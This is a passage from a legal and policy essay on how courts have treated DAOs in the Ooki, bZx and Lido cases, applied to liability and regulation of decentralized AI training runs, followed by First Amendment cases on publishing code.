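Before a case can go ahead, the plaintiff has to serve the defendant, which means formally delivering the court papers. The CFTC could find no office, officer or agent of Ooki DAO, so it sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The federal judge hearing the case in San Francisco approved this method in a short order on October 3 (Orrick, 2022).

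Four outside groups objected: the DeFi Education Fund, a lawyers' and developers' group called LeXpunK, and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that suing a DAO is like suing the internet because a DAO is a technology, and that the CFTC should have found and served individual token holders.

Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected these arguments in his December 20 *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). The CFTC was suing the people who used the keys, he wrote, just as it could have sued bZeroX for using them. The DAO had also plainly received the papers, since its members had discussed them in the forum, its Twitter account had mentioned them, and token holders had voted informally on how to respond.

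At a hearing that month the CFTC revealed that Bean and Kistner still held tokens. Orrick had the agency serve them too, as a precaution.

### Who is a member?

The CFTC treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that, like many clubs, has no corporate charter but can sue and be sued in its own name. California law defines one as two or more people "joined by mutual consent for common lawful purpose". The group must also use a common name, and fairness must require a court to recognize it.

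Orrick found that the CFTC had alleged all of this. The token holders' common purpose was to govern the DAO, and they had consented to that role by holding tokens, since anyone who didn't want it could sell. The objectors cited cases in which California courts had refused to treat street gangs as associations because their purpose was criminal, but Orrick answered that anyone who follows the rules can lawfully run a commodity exchange. On fairness, he wrote that the protocol was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible."

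He also suggested that holders who never vote still belong to the DAO, because the point of a governance token is the right to vote and nobody had offered him another reason for owning one. An obvious other reason is that the price might go up. It would be odd to say that everyone who bought Tornado Cash's token for that reason had joined together to govern a mixer.

The CFTC itself had used a narrower definition, under which the members were the holders who had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger criticized this in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions* (2022). She imagined two people with the same tokens, only one of whom takes part in the DAO's single vote, on a matter unrelated to commodities law. Under this definition, the voter joins the association and may be personally liable for everything it does illegally, while the other person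 risks nothing. Even voting to make the DAO obey the law would have this effect, so token holders would be safest staying out of governance.

Mersinger also objected to the legal basis for holding members liable. The Commodity Exchange Act covers associations but does not make each member liable for an association's violations. The CFTC based that liability on two contract disputes and a lawsuit over a broken leg, all between private parties under state law. She thought a government agency should not impose penalties on this basis, especially without first asking for public comment.

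Her alternative was to charge Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting, which the Act does provide for. The CFTC would have had to show that the DAO broke the law, that the founders knew what it was doing, and that they intentionally helped. Bean and Kistner had set up the DAO to run the same illegal business, told the public why, and kept promoting it. This seems the better theory because it makes people liable for what they did, and the CFTC could have used it against the founders without deciding whether every voter was a member. But to use it against an anonymous holder who had voted to keep the business going, the CFTC would have had to find that person.

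### The judgment of June 2023

Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. A lawyer at the asset manager Grayscale explained in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that doing so would have identified a person as a member and perhaps made them liable for the DAO's conduct. Judge Orrick called the absence a strategic decision and ruled for the CFTC by default on June 8, 2023.

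In a default judgment, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. On that assumption, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) concludes that Ooki DAO was an association, and therefore a "person" under the Act, and that it broke the law by offering leveraged trades off a registered exchange, acting as an unregistered broker and failing to check its customers' identities. The penalty was $214,514 for each violation, or $643,542 in all, slightly more than the fees bZeroX said it had collected before the handover.

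Orrick also permanently banned the DAO from trading commodities and from registering with the CFTC. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) required the DAO, and any American web host or domain registrar that learned of the order, to take down the DAO's website. The hosts and registrars also had to keep their records about the site and tell the CFTC about any other sites the DAO ran.

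The CFTC (2023) called the decision "precedent-setting", and its enforcement director, Ian McGinley, described it as a wake-up call to anyone who hoped to avoid the law by forming a DAO. Other judges don't have to follow it. Default judgments are usually poor tests of a legal theory because the defendant doesn't appear, but this one was a better test than most because lawyers for the four outside groups argued at length that a DAO was not an association. They also disputed that Ooki DAO could operate the protocol, but the court rejected that argument because the DAO's token holders controlled the keys.

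The fine was hard to collect. It was against the DAO, whose treasury paid out when token holders voted for it, and the judgment did not order any individual to pay. Orrick had written in December that it was "not clear" the CFTC could make token holders supply the money. Unless a bank or exchange that would obey a court held some of the treasury, the agency needed the cooperation of the token holders, who had ignored its lawsuit.

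The order was also better suited to closing a website than to stopping a protocol. Orrick thought that removing the site might be the only way to give his injunction any effect, because the public reached the contracts through it. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* points out that he did not require anyone to shut down the blockchain protocol. Yet Ooki DAO, unlike the makers of Tornado Cash's pools, could pause its contracts if somebody proposed it and won the vote. The two holders whom the CFTC could name were no help, because their lawyer said they were no longer allowed to vote, and their settlement barred them from taking part in the DAO.

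A DAO can settle an enforcement case if its token holders agree. In 2024 the DAO behind Mango Markets, the protocol that Avraham Eisenberg drained, settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission after its token holders voted in favor. The DAO and two affiliated entities agreed to pay nearly $700,000 in penalties. So in the Ooki case, the members' refusal to take part was a bigger obstacle than the DAO's technology.

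### When token holders are partners

Private plaintiffs facing an empty or inaccessible DAO treasury have argued that the DAO is a general partnership, in which each partner is personally liable for the debts. In California, people form a partnership when they associate "to carry on as coowners a business for profit", even if they don't intend to form one. This rule might also apply to contributors to a shared training run. Courts look at whether the supposed partners can take part in management, whether they share profits and losses, and whether they have contributed money, property or work.

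The first suit concerned the same protocol. In November 2021 a bZx developer opened a Word document attached to a phishing email, which let a hacker steal the developer's private keys. The keys controlled users' money on two of the three blockchains where bZx ran, and the hacker took about $55 million. The DAO offered the victims tokens that it would buy back, but so slowly that, according to the complaint, repaying everyone would take thousands of years.

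In *Christian Sarcuni, et al. v. bZx DAO, et al* (2023), nineteen users who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each in a hack, and $1.7 million in total, sued for negligence in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. Claims for purely financial loss usually fail, but the judge, Larry Burns, found that bZx plausibly had a special relationship with its users. bZx had told them not to worry about hackers, and at least one of three earlier hacks had begun with phishing, as this one did. The defendants argued that users kept custody of their own assets, but Burns gave this little weight because one developer's keys could be used to empty the accounts.

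On March 27, 2023, Burns ruled that the users had adequately alleged a partnership, because token holders could propose and vote on how to run the business and could vote to distribute the treasury among themselves. The defendants objected that the complaint said only that holders could share profits, not that they had agreed to, but Burns treated profit-sharing as evidence of a partnership rather than a requirement. The defendants also called unlimited liability for every token holder a radical expansion of partnership law. Burns was unsympathetic, since the founders, who had started with a limited-liability company and given it up, could have registered the DAO as one and had chosen not to.

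Burns then asked which defendants had held tokens, because on this theory "anyone holding a BZRX token is a partner". The complaint alleged that Kistner, Bean and two investors, Hashed International and AGE Crypto, had taken part in decisions, which was enough because only token holders could do that. He dismissed Leveragebox, the founders' other company, because the complaint did not say that it held tokens or shared in the profits, although it had run one of the trading products. He dismissed bZeroX because it had dissolved before the hack and the complaint did not say that it had held tokens. He also dismissed the claims against Bean, for a reason unrelated to token holding.

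In 2024, another California judge considered a case against a bigger business, Lido DAO. Lido pools people's ether and stakes it, which means putting it up as collateral to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum. At the time it was staking about $30 billion worth of ether and had more than 70 employees. Andrew Samuels had bought about 132 of Lido's LDO tokens, worth perhaps a few hundred dollars, on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued on behalf of everyone who had acquired LDO since December 2022, claiming that Lido DAO had illegally sold unregistered securities. He also sued four investment firms as partners in the DAO.

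In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al* (2024), a company called Dolphin, which said it had no connection with the DAO, argued that Lido was just software. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this, noting that software does not hire staff. The investment firms argued only that Lido was not a partnership, and he rejected that too on November 18. According to the complaint, a number of people had agreed to run a staking business expecting to profit from it, and he considered that enough to allege a partnership.

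Chhabria kept three of the four firms in the case. Paradigm had bought 100 million LDO, a tenth of the original supply, and had reportedly guided Lido's development and written code. Andreessen Horowitz had invested $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote to sell itself more of them. Chhabria dismissed the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not show that it had helped to run anything, although it had bought tokens and Lido had called it a "strategic partner". The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* wrongly lists Robot Ventures among the partners, and its headline is also wrong because Chhabria had not held anyone liable.

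*DAOs Watch Out* (2024), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, concludes that the ruling rested mainly on the firms having "meaningfully participated" in governance. That test is much narrower than the one in *Sarcuni*, as a few typical cases show.

| | CFTC's definition in the Ooki case | *Sarcuni* | Samuels's theory in *Lido* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fund with 10% of the tokens that votes and advises the developers** | Member | Partner | Partner |
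| **A small holder who once voted against a proposal** | Member | Partner | Probably not a partner |
| **A speculator who never votes** | Not a member | Partner | Not a partner, if the holding is small |
| **A paid developer with no tokens** | Not a member | Probably not a partner | Probably not a partner |

Chhabria did not commit to Samuels's theory, writing that the evidence might show a partnership of only the founders or one that included everybody who held any LDO. In September 2023, another judge had let a similar case proceed, *Houghton v. Leshner*, which buyers of the COMP token had brought against Compound's founders and investors. Chhabria quoted that judge's view that the "exact contours of liability" were better settled on a full record of evidence.

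All three rulings came at the pleading stage, when a judge accepts the plaintiff's version of events and decides only whether it could support a claim. None of them made a token holder pay anything, but they let the plaintiffs seek the defendants' internal documents and gave wealthy investors a reason to consider settling.

If a court decides the question on evidence, the *Sarcuni* theory that token holders are partners will be hard to defend. People normally need the existing partners' consent to join a partnership, whereas anyone can buy a governance token on an exchange without the other holders knowing. A new partner is also not personally liable for debts from before they joined, so a court would have to work out who held tokens on the day of the hack. Many of them would have had too few votes to change anything. The case against a firm like Paradigm is much stronger, because it allegedly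 owned a tenth of the business and helped to direct it, and it could have insisted on a company with limited liability before investing.

### Buying protection with a name and address

DAOs that do register can usually avoid this risk. California's partnership statute does not apply to a group formed under another law, including another state's. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* lists Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming as having passed laws that limit liability for DAOs by the time of *Sarcuni*. Wyoming's law, which JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* calls its "DAO LLCs" law, lets a DAO become a limited liability company, whose members can generally lose only what they put in.

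In 2024, Wyoming added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, a legal form that suits large groups of strangers better. It needs at least 100 members and can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its members are not liable for its debts just because they belong to it. It may run a business, but it has to put the profits toward its nonprofit purpose and cannot pay ordinary dividends. Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt this form in 2025, a few months before they turned on the fee switch.

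A DAO that takes this protection becomes easier to find. A Wyoming DAO company must keep a registered agent in the state to accept lawsuits, and its public filing must identify the smart contracts used to run it. The nonprofit form has fewer requirements, but somebody still has to sign its contracts and tax returns. Ordinary token holders can stay anonymous under both forms, so a regulator can learn whom to serve and who signed the accounts, but not who voted.

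Registering makes sense for most DAOs. The holders give up the hope that nobody can sue the organization, which was already slim after the Ooki case, and in return a judgment against it should be collectible only from the treasury. Victims may be worse off. If bZx had registered before the hack, its users could have served their lawsuit easily, but they would have had a harder time collecting from its investors. Registering also doesn't protect people from liability for their own acts. Bean and Kistner could still have faced a charge of aiding and abetting, and the developer who opened the attachment a claim for negligence.

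The protection is least useful to founders who want what Kistner described on that call, a business that keeps earning fees without anyone having to answer to a regulator. To get it, they would have to put a name on the paperwork, and an agency like the CFTC could then order the organization to register or stop trading.

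## Who answers for a decentralized training run

A decentralized training run can have most of the features that made Ooki DAO hard to sue, including anonymous members, a token and no legal form. It also has contributors whose machines do the training, a group Ooki lacked. If the finished model harms someone, a court may have to decide which of these people trained it. So far that looks easier than it sounds, because each of the best-known projects has had an identifiable company or team behind it.

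### What people have trained this way

The startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in late 2024. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a later and larger run, reports that INTELLECT-1 used at most 14 machines at once, with 112 chips in total, and accepted only approved contributors. In its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), Prime Intellect thanked 26 of these contributors for providing computing power. Some were companies such as Hugging Face, but many appear only under online handles such as "kiteman".

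Prime Intellect let anyone join its next run, described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025). The run further trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training program reinforces whatever worked. More than 800 machines generated the attempts, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The results were mixed, since Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. For the larger INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to a centralized setup.

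Another startup, Nous Research, runs a training network called Psyche, which uses the Solana blockchain to coordinate machines. Its Consilience model has 40 billion parameters. The company said in *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* that it would screen contributors during a test phase and open the network to everyone later. It has since used Psyche to train Hermes 4.3, which *Introducing Hermes 4.3* calls its first production model "post-trained entirely on the Psyche network". Post-training is the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

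Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI described in March 2026, is much bigger, with 72 billion parameters. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in newly created crypto tokens for AI-related work. Anyone could take part without approval, but Covenant AI expected each contributor to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-center chips. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run.

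In each round, a contributor's machines trained for about 20 minutes on data assigned to them, then uploaded a compressed summary of how their copy of the weights had changed. A validator, a program that scores contributions, tested some of these summaries to see whether they improved the model and penalized contributors who seemed to be copying each other's work. It then chose up to 20 summaries, and every machine averaged them into its own copy. In an average round, about 24 contributors submitted work and the validator used about 17 of the submissions.

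Covenant-72B appears to be the largest model that anyone has fully trained from scratch in a decentralized run. Training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, assuming six per parameter per token. A Bittensor project called Chutes has tested a training method at 176 billion parameters, but only for feasibility, according to TAO Daily's *Chutes (SN64) Releases Parallax, a New Blueprint for Decentralized MoE Training*. The planned Teutonic-II has about 110 billion parameters, but its published starting version contained only random numbers, according to a copy of its description in greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. Because only about 7.3 billion of its parameters work on any one token, each token should take roughly a tenth of the operations that Covenant-72B needed.

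Decentralized training runs are far behind the leading models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computing behind models such as xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B falls in the same range. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compares the roughly 160 chips used to train Covenant-72B with the tens to hundreds of thousands that frontier developers use. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of those developers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of a Llama 2 model that Meta released in 2023.

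Epoch AI thinks decentralized projects are unlikely to gather enough chips to train at frontier scale this decade, although their methods could work at that scale. Decentralized runs have been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, though it doubts the trends will continue.

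### Who runs them

The projects differ a good deal in how much they leave to contributors.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Teutonic-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could contribute?** | Approved contributors | Approved contributors | Anyone with enough chips | Anyone |
| **Who supplied the training software?** | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Each contributor |
| **Who chose the training data?** | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Each contributor |
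| **Who decided which work counted?** | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | A validator using Covenant AI's rules | An evaluation program using the organizers' rules |
| **Who published the weights?** | Prime Intellect | The Psyche Foundation | Covenant AI | An account called dendriteholdings |

Covenant AI kept more control than its open entry rule implies. Its researchers prepared the data and stored it where contributors could download it. When fewer contributors joined than planned, the researchers changed the schedule that sets how far the weights move at each step, and they made another adjustment when progress stalled near the end. They also did the final fine-tuning for conversation outside the network. Contributors held copies of the model throughout but made none of these decisions.

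Some people also have unusual power over Bittensor itself. On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people hold the keys needed to upgrade the network, and Dare said that the co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments of new tokens to Covenant AI. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* describes these payments as the team's income.

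Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's projects, and that this reduced their payments just as any other holder's sale would. But The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that he did not respond to the claim about the upgrade keys. Even if his account is accurate, one large investor could cut a training team's income by selling.

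Steeves predicted that the departure would lead to projects that run "headless". A replacement called Teutonic started within days, and TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* credits Steeves with designing it. Contributors take the current best model, train it further however they like, and submit the result as a challenger. If the challenger predicts text measurably better on the same samples, it becomes the new "king", and its owner collects all of the project's new tokens until someone does better.

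The contest went through 2,163 challenges and 203 changes of king between June 2 and August 10, 2026, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The winner has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above the score of the much larger Covenant-72B. No coordinator told contributors what data to use or how long to train, so this is the closest of these projects to a headless run. But somebody still set the rules, adjusted the test data during the contest and uploaded the winner. The suggested citation for the model lists four people, with Steeves first, which would give a plaintiff names to start with.

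### Partners, members and suppliers

In the bZx and Lido cases, judges allowed plaintiffs to argue that a DAO's token holders were partners, each personally liable for its debts. Unlike token holders, contributors of computing power supply work and equipment, which counts toward partnership, but they mostly have no say in management.

Suppose a company starts a training project without registering it as a separate organization. Three hundred contributors earn governance tokens for each accepted update. The company sells access to the finished model, and the first year's profit of $4 million goes to people who lock up their tokens in order to vote. The token holders vote to market the model to hospitals for calculating drug doses, with little testing. The model gets some doses badly wrong, and a court awards the patients' families $12 million.

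The company is the easiest party to hold liable because it designed and managed the run and shared in the profits. It would probably be liable for its own carelessness even if no partnership existed. Its shareholders would normally be protected because they own the company rather than the project directly.

A data center that did 5% of the accepted work and sold its tokens as soon as they arrived looks like a supplier. Partnership law does not presume that people are partners if their share of the profits is payment for services or rent. The project assigned the data center its data, graded its work and could reject it. The data center could also stop whenever it wanted, as most suppliers can.

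A second data center did the same work but locked up its tokens, voted for the hospital plan and received 3% of the year's profit, or $120,000. It contributed work, took part in management and shared the profits, which is nearly everything a court looks for in a partner. If it is a partner, the families could try to collect the full $12 million from it once the project's own assets ran out. It could ask the other partners to pay their shares, but it would have to find them first.

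As in a DAO, a small holder who voted against the hospital plan and received $80, or a passive one who never voted, is a partner under the broad bZx theory but probably not under the narrower Lido one. The broad theory makes even less sense here than it did for bZx, because a passive holder who bought a token on an exchange neither trained the model nor decided how to use it.

Contributors would also be in a stronger position if the company had promised them 2% of revenue instead of tokens that carry a share of profit, because sharing gross revenue does not by itself make people partners. Unlike a partner, who shares losses, a supplier on commission gets paid even when the business loses money.

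Membership in an unincorporated association, the theory that the CFTC used against Ooki DAO, is easier to prove. People who knowingly join a shared run agree to pursue a common purpose, so contributors who sign up to help build the model could well be members. A cloud company that only rents them chips would not be. Token holders who vote would also be members under the CFTC's definition, and Judge Orrick's reasoning might include passive ones. But membership does not automatically make someone liable for the association's debts. Treating the group as an association mainly allows a plaintiff to sue it by name.

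### Taking away the profit

Suppose instead that a university professor organizes the same run. Contributors donate computing power, nobody issues a token, and the weights are free. A partnership requires a business for profit, so the families couldn't hold anyone liable as a partner. INTELLECT-1's contributors were in much the same position if they only donated computing power. Prime Intellect may hope to make money from its work, but helping it doesn't make a donor its partner.

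The project could still be an association, because a common purpose does not have to be profitable. In California, though, members of a nonprofit association are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. The families could win a judgment against the group and collect nothing because it has no assets. They would have a better claim against the professor, or whoever else decided to offer an untested model to hospitals, because people are responsible for their own negligence whether or not they are paid.

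Removing the profit therefore protects most contributors without making the model any safer. That protection seems fair for volunteers who had no say in the model's release. It would be less fair if the organizers gave away the weights but kept a large stock of tokens that gained value as the model became popular. A plaintiff could reasonably call that a for-profit business, even if the organizers described it differently on their website.

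### Does anyone count as the developer?

The AI statutes apply whether or not anyone profits, but only to someone who meets their definitions. Training Covenant-72B took less than a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, so the law does not cover it. A future run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would pass that threshold, but if 1,000 contributors shared the work equally, each would perform only 2 × 10²³, and none would be a "frontier developer" alone.

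The coordinator probably counts as a developer. A company that rents all its chips from a cloud provider has plainly "used" that computing power. A coordinator that directs contributors' chips is in a similar position, though it could point out that the contributors were free to ignore it. If a court decided that the coordinator was not a developer, the state could argue that the whole group was an association and that the association was the developer. Judge Orrick accepted that kind of argument under the Commodity Exchange Act, but no court appears to have considered it under an AI statute.

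At present, SB 53's revenue test leaves a bigger gap in the law's coverage than the number of participants does. The startups in this field earn far less than the $500 million threshold, and the revenue of a large cloud company that contributed chips would not normally count toward their total unless one controlled the other. Even a coordinator that admitted to being a frontier developer would therefore avoid most of the law's duties.

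The European Union's definition of a "provider" works better here, because the European Commission's guidelines cover models built by a consortium. The coordinator is usually the provider, though in some cases the consortium itself may be. Covenant-72B's training compute was nearly five times the Commission's guideline of 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model, and Covenant AI published the model under its own name, so the company would be the natural provider.

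Teutonic-I is a harder case. It would reach 10²³ operations after about two trillion tokens of training, but someone would have to ask every contributor whose work went into the winning model to find out whether it did. The work behind losing challengers probably would not count toward the total, because the final model does not descend from them. Whoever published the winner under the Teutonic name looks like the provider. But if the rules applied, that person would have to summarize the training data, and might not know what data strangers had used. The organizers could solve both problems by requiring each contributor to report its data and computing along with its challenger.

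### The missing off-switch

A decentralized training run might be impossible to stop. Kryś and colleagues warn that in a fully peer-to-peer network, the authorities might find "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They are also concerned about running finished models on such networks, especially agents, which act on their own over long periods. The owners of large clusters can refuse to run an ordinary open-weight model, but a network of thousands of volunteers' machines might have no owner who could refuse.

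That describes a possible future more than any present project. Covenant AI could have stopped its run by stopping the validator, and the contributors exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes a design in which each machine trains only one block of the model and never holds the rest. In the paper's main shared experiment, on a single eight-chip machine, a coordinator still combined the blocks. The design would allow a group of peers to do this instead, which would make it much harder to find a way to stop a run.

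Such a design could also help contributors in court. Someone who trained one of many blocks and never had a complete model to publish has a good argument that somebody else released it.

Supporters of decentralized training see the lack of a single controller as an advantage. The same technology that makes a model hard to stop could prevent a few companies, or a hostile government, from deciding who may use AI. Clark writes that decentralized training could shift the frontier from a few companies to "a larger federated collective", if it ever catches up. Kryś and colleagues add that people could train models on private records, such as car data, without handing them to a central company, which might also help countries cooperate while keeping their data within their borders.

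The benefits have been modest so far. Covenant-72B's weights are free under a permissive licence, which helps people who could never have trained such a model. But its contributors needed data-center hardware and had no vote on its design, and the dispute with Steeves suggests that power over Bittensor is fairly concentrated too. The added danger is also modest, because companies already publish much more capable open-weight models. The danger would grow if those companies stopped publishing and decentralized projects became the main source of powerful open models.

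### Three places to put the duty

Suing a training project as a group requires no new law. A plaintiff could serve the project through its forum or chat channels, as the CFTC served Ooki DAO, and ask a court to treat it as an association or a partnership. The weights would probably be public by the time of a judgment, so the suit would mainly be a way to get compensation. That compensation may be hard to collect if the project's treasury holds mostly its own tokens, because a serious lawsuit could lower their price. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours of Covenant AI's announcement, and a lawsuit could cause a similar drop.

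Lawmakers could instead require every run above a certain size to name a responsible coordinator. The coordinator would report the combined computing power, assess the model before release and answer questions from regulators. If a project named nobody, the law could give these duties to whoever set its rules for accepting work or published the finished weights. This would suit existing projects, since each had someone in those roles. It would also remove the incentive to hand a project to "the community", as bZx's founders did.

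The definition of a coordinator should exclude volunteers who only fix bugs or answer questions in a chat channel, because sensible people will stop volunteering if it makes them liable for the whole run. The duties should fall on the people who make decisions such as which data to use and whether to release the model. Coordinators should be able to meet those duties by testing the model properly, without having to promise that nobody will ever misuse it.

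The remaining option is to regulate the companies that supply the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the use of cloud companies' billing records as possible now and identity checks on large customers as possible soon. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Counters inside the chips, which could measure computing directly, would take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread.

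Supplier duties apply before there is any model to publish, but a supplier sees only its own customers, and contributors who own their chips may have no supplier to watch them. Ansari also notes that regulators still rely on developers to report their own computing and have no independent way to check it. To add up the computing used in a decentralized run, a regulator would need records from many companies, in several countries, about customers who are mostly doing nothing wrong. That is a lot of surveillance for models at the level of Covenant-72B, though it might be justified for runs near the frontier.

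For now, naming a coordinator is the best of these remedies because it is cheap and current runs have a coordinator to name. It would be least useful for a true peer-to-peer run in which the weights became public automatically. Even then, somebody would have to write the software and persuade strangers to contribute chips, and a regulator could require that person to register before the run began.

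## Whether publishing code or weights is protected speech

Requiring developers to register before they publish a program or start a training run may conflict with the First Amendment. Developers have argued since the 1990s that code is speech, and American courts have partly agreed. But governments can restrict speech if they have a good enough reason, and they have nearly always won in cases about software.

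### Speech, conduct and permission to publish

The First Amendment protects speech much more strongly than conduct, and many acts combine the two. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction two years later. The government wanted men to keep their cards so that the draft ran smoothly, and it would have had the same reason to punish someone who burned a card to light a stove.

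A law like this, which burdens speech only as a side effect, must pass intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A law that targets speech for its content must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. It requires a compelling interest and a very close fit between that interest and the restriction.

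Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Nixon administration failed to keep newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. To get a court to block publication, the government generally has to show that it will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge in Wisconsin thought the government had shown this for an article that The Progressive magazine planned to publish on how a hydrogen bomb works. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the subject, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible restrictions on AI.

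### Encryption programs and DVDs

In the 1990s, American export rules treated encryption software as a kind of weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department refused permission for both, and he sued.

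In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that the export rules were a prior restraint without proper standards. It added that much software is not expressive, and it took no position on object code, the version that a computer executes. The court soon agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion, which ended its legal force. Before the rehearing, the government settled and let Bernstein post Snuffle, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024).

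*Junger v. Daley* (2000) was a smaller but more lasting victory for developers. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his website for teaching. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it required the export controls to pass only intermediate scrutiny, and sent the case back for the trial judge to apply that test. The judge never did, because the government had by then given up the controls.

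In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech, but noted that anyone could use it to decrypt a film almost instantly without understanding the code. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress had banned such programs for what they did, not for any idea they expressed, and it upheld an order that kept the program off Corley's website. *Corley* is less famous than *Bernstein*, but it binds federal judges in New York, where prosecutors charged Roman Storm.

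### Storm's speech defense

Storm asked Judge Failla to dismiss his charges, arguing in part that the government was punishing him for publishing code. She refused in September 2024. She accepted that code can express ideas but held that what it does when it runs is not speech, and *Corley* left her little choice. The laws against moving and hiding criminal money would apply in the same way to someone who used paper ledgers. Storm can raise his speech argument again on appeal if his conviction stands.

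In his motion for acquittal, Storm complains that prosecutors held the lack of identity checks against him. In *Software is Speech*, a paper for Coin Center, Van Valkenburgh and Pieper (2026) turn this complaint into a constitutional argument. They say that requiring a developer to write identity checks into a program is compelled speech, because the developer has to publish the government's idea of how finance should work. This goes too far. Car software has to limit emissions, and nobody thinks that rule forces engineers to express a view about air pollution. They answer that such rules govern how people use a machine, while a software developer only publishes the design. That fairly describes the Tornado Cash pools, but Storm and his colleagues also ran a website.

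### Newsletters and clients

Coin Center's main argument is about licensing and relies on *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The Securities and Exchange Commission had barred Christopher Lowe from working as an investment adviser after several criminal convictions, but he kept selling newsletters with stock tips. The Supreme Court ruled that the licensing law for advisers did not cover impersonal advice sold to the general public. In a separate opinion, Justice Byron White wrote that a professional takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercises judgment for that client. He considered a license requirement for someone who does neither to be a license requirement for speech.

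Van Valkenburgh and Pieper make the same distinction for software. They argue that the government may require a license from a developer who acts as a user's agent, holds the user's assets or keeps the power to make decisions about them, but not from one who only publishes and maintains a program, however useful or profitable it is. Publishers could still face a fraud suit if they lied about what their software did.

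The paper's best example is a vault, a smart contract that invests users' deposits. If someone chooses a vault with a fixed strategy, the developer has published a strategy and the user has adopted it. If the developer can change the strategy at any time, and users can refuse only by withdrawing their money, the developer is managing other people's investments. A vault that switches to a new strategy unless the user objects falls between the two, and the paper calls it the first difficult case. Under this test, nobody would need a licence to publish the Tornado Cash pools. Compound's token holders, who can replace the code that handles everyone's deposits, would have a much weaker case for going without one.

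This would be a sensible rule for Congress to adopt, but *Lowe* does not establish it. Only three justices signed White's opinion, and the majority was interpreting a statute, not the Constitution. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit also upheld a licensing rule for software that never handled customers' money. The court held that the sellers of a trading program had to register with the CFTC because customers were supposed to follow the program's signals mechanically.

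Coin Center's rule would also be of limited help to Storm, because the jury convicted him under the criminal-proceeds part of Section 1960, which applies whether or not a business has a licence.

### The government's record in court

Kyle Langvardt, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the crypto industry's speech arguments range from weak to frivolous. His paper *Crypto's First Amendment Hustle* counts nine rulings since 2000 in which a court considered such a claim beyond the opening stage of a case. The government's position won every time, though some of the rulings were only preliminary. One defendant had exported to Iran software for simulating nuclear reactors, and other cases concerned files for printing guns.

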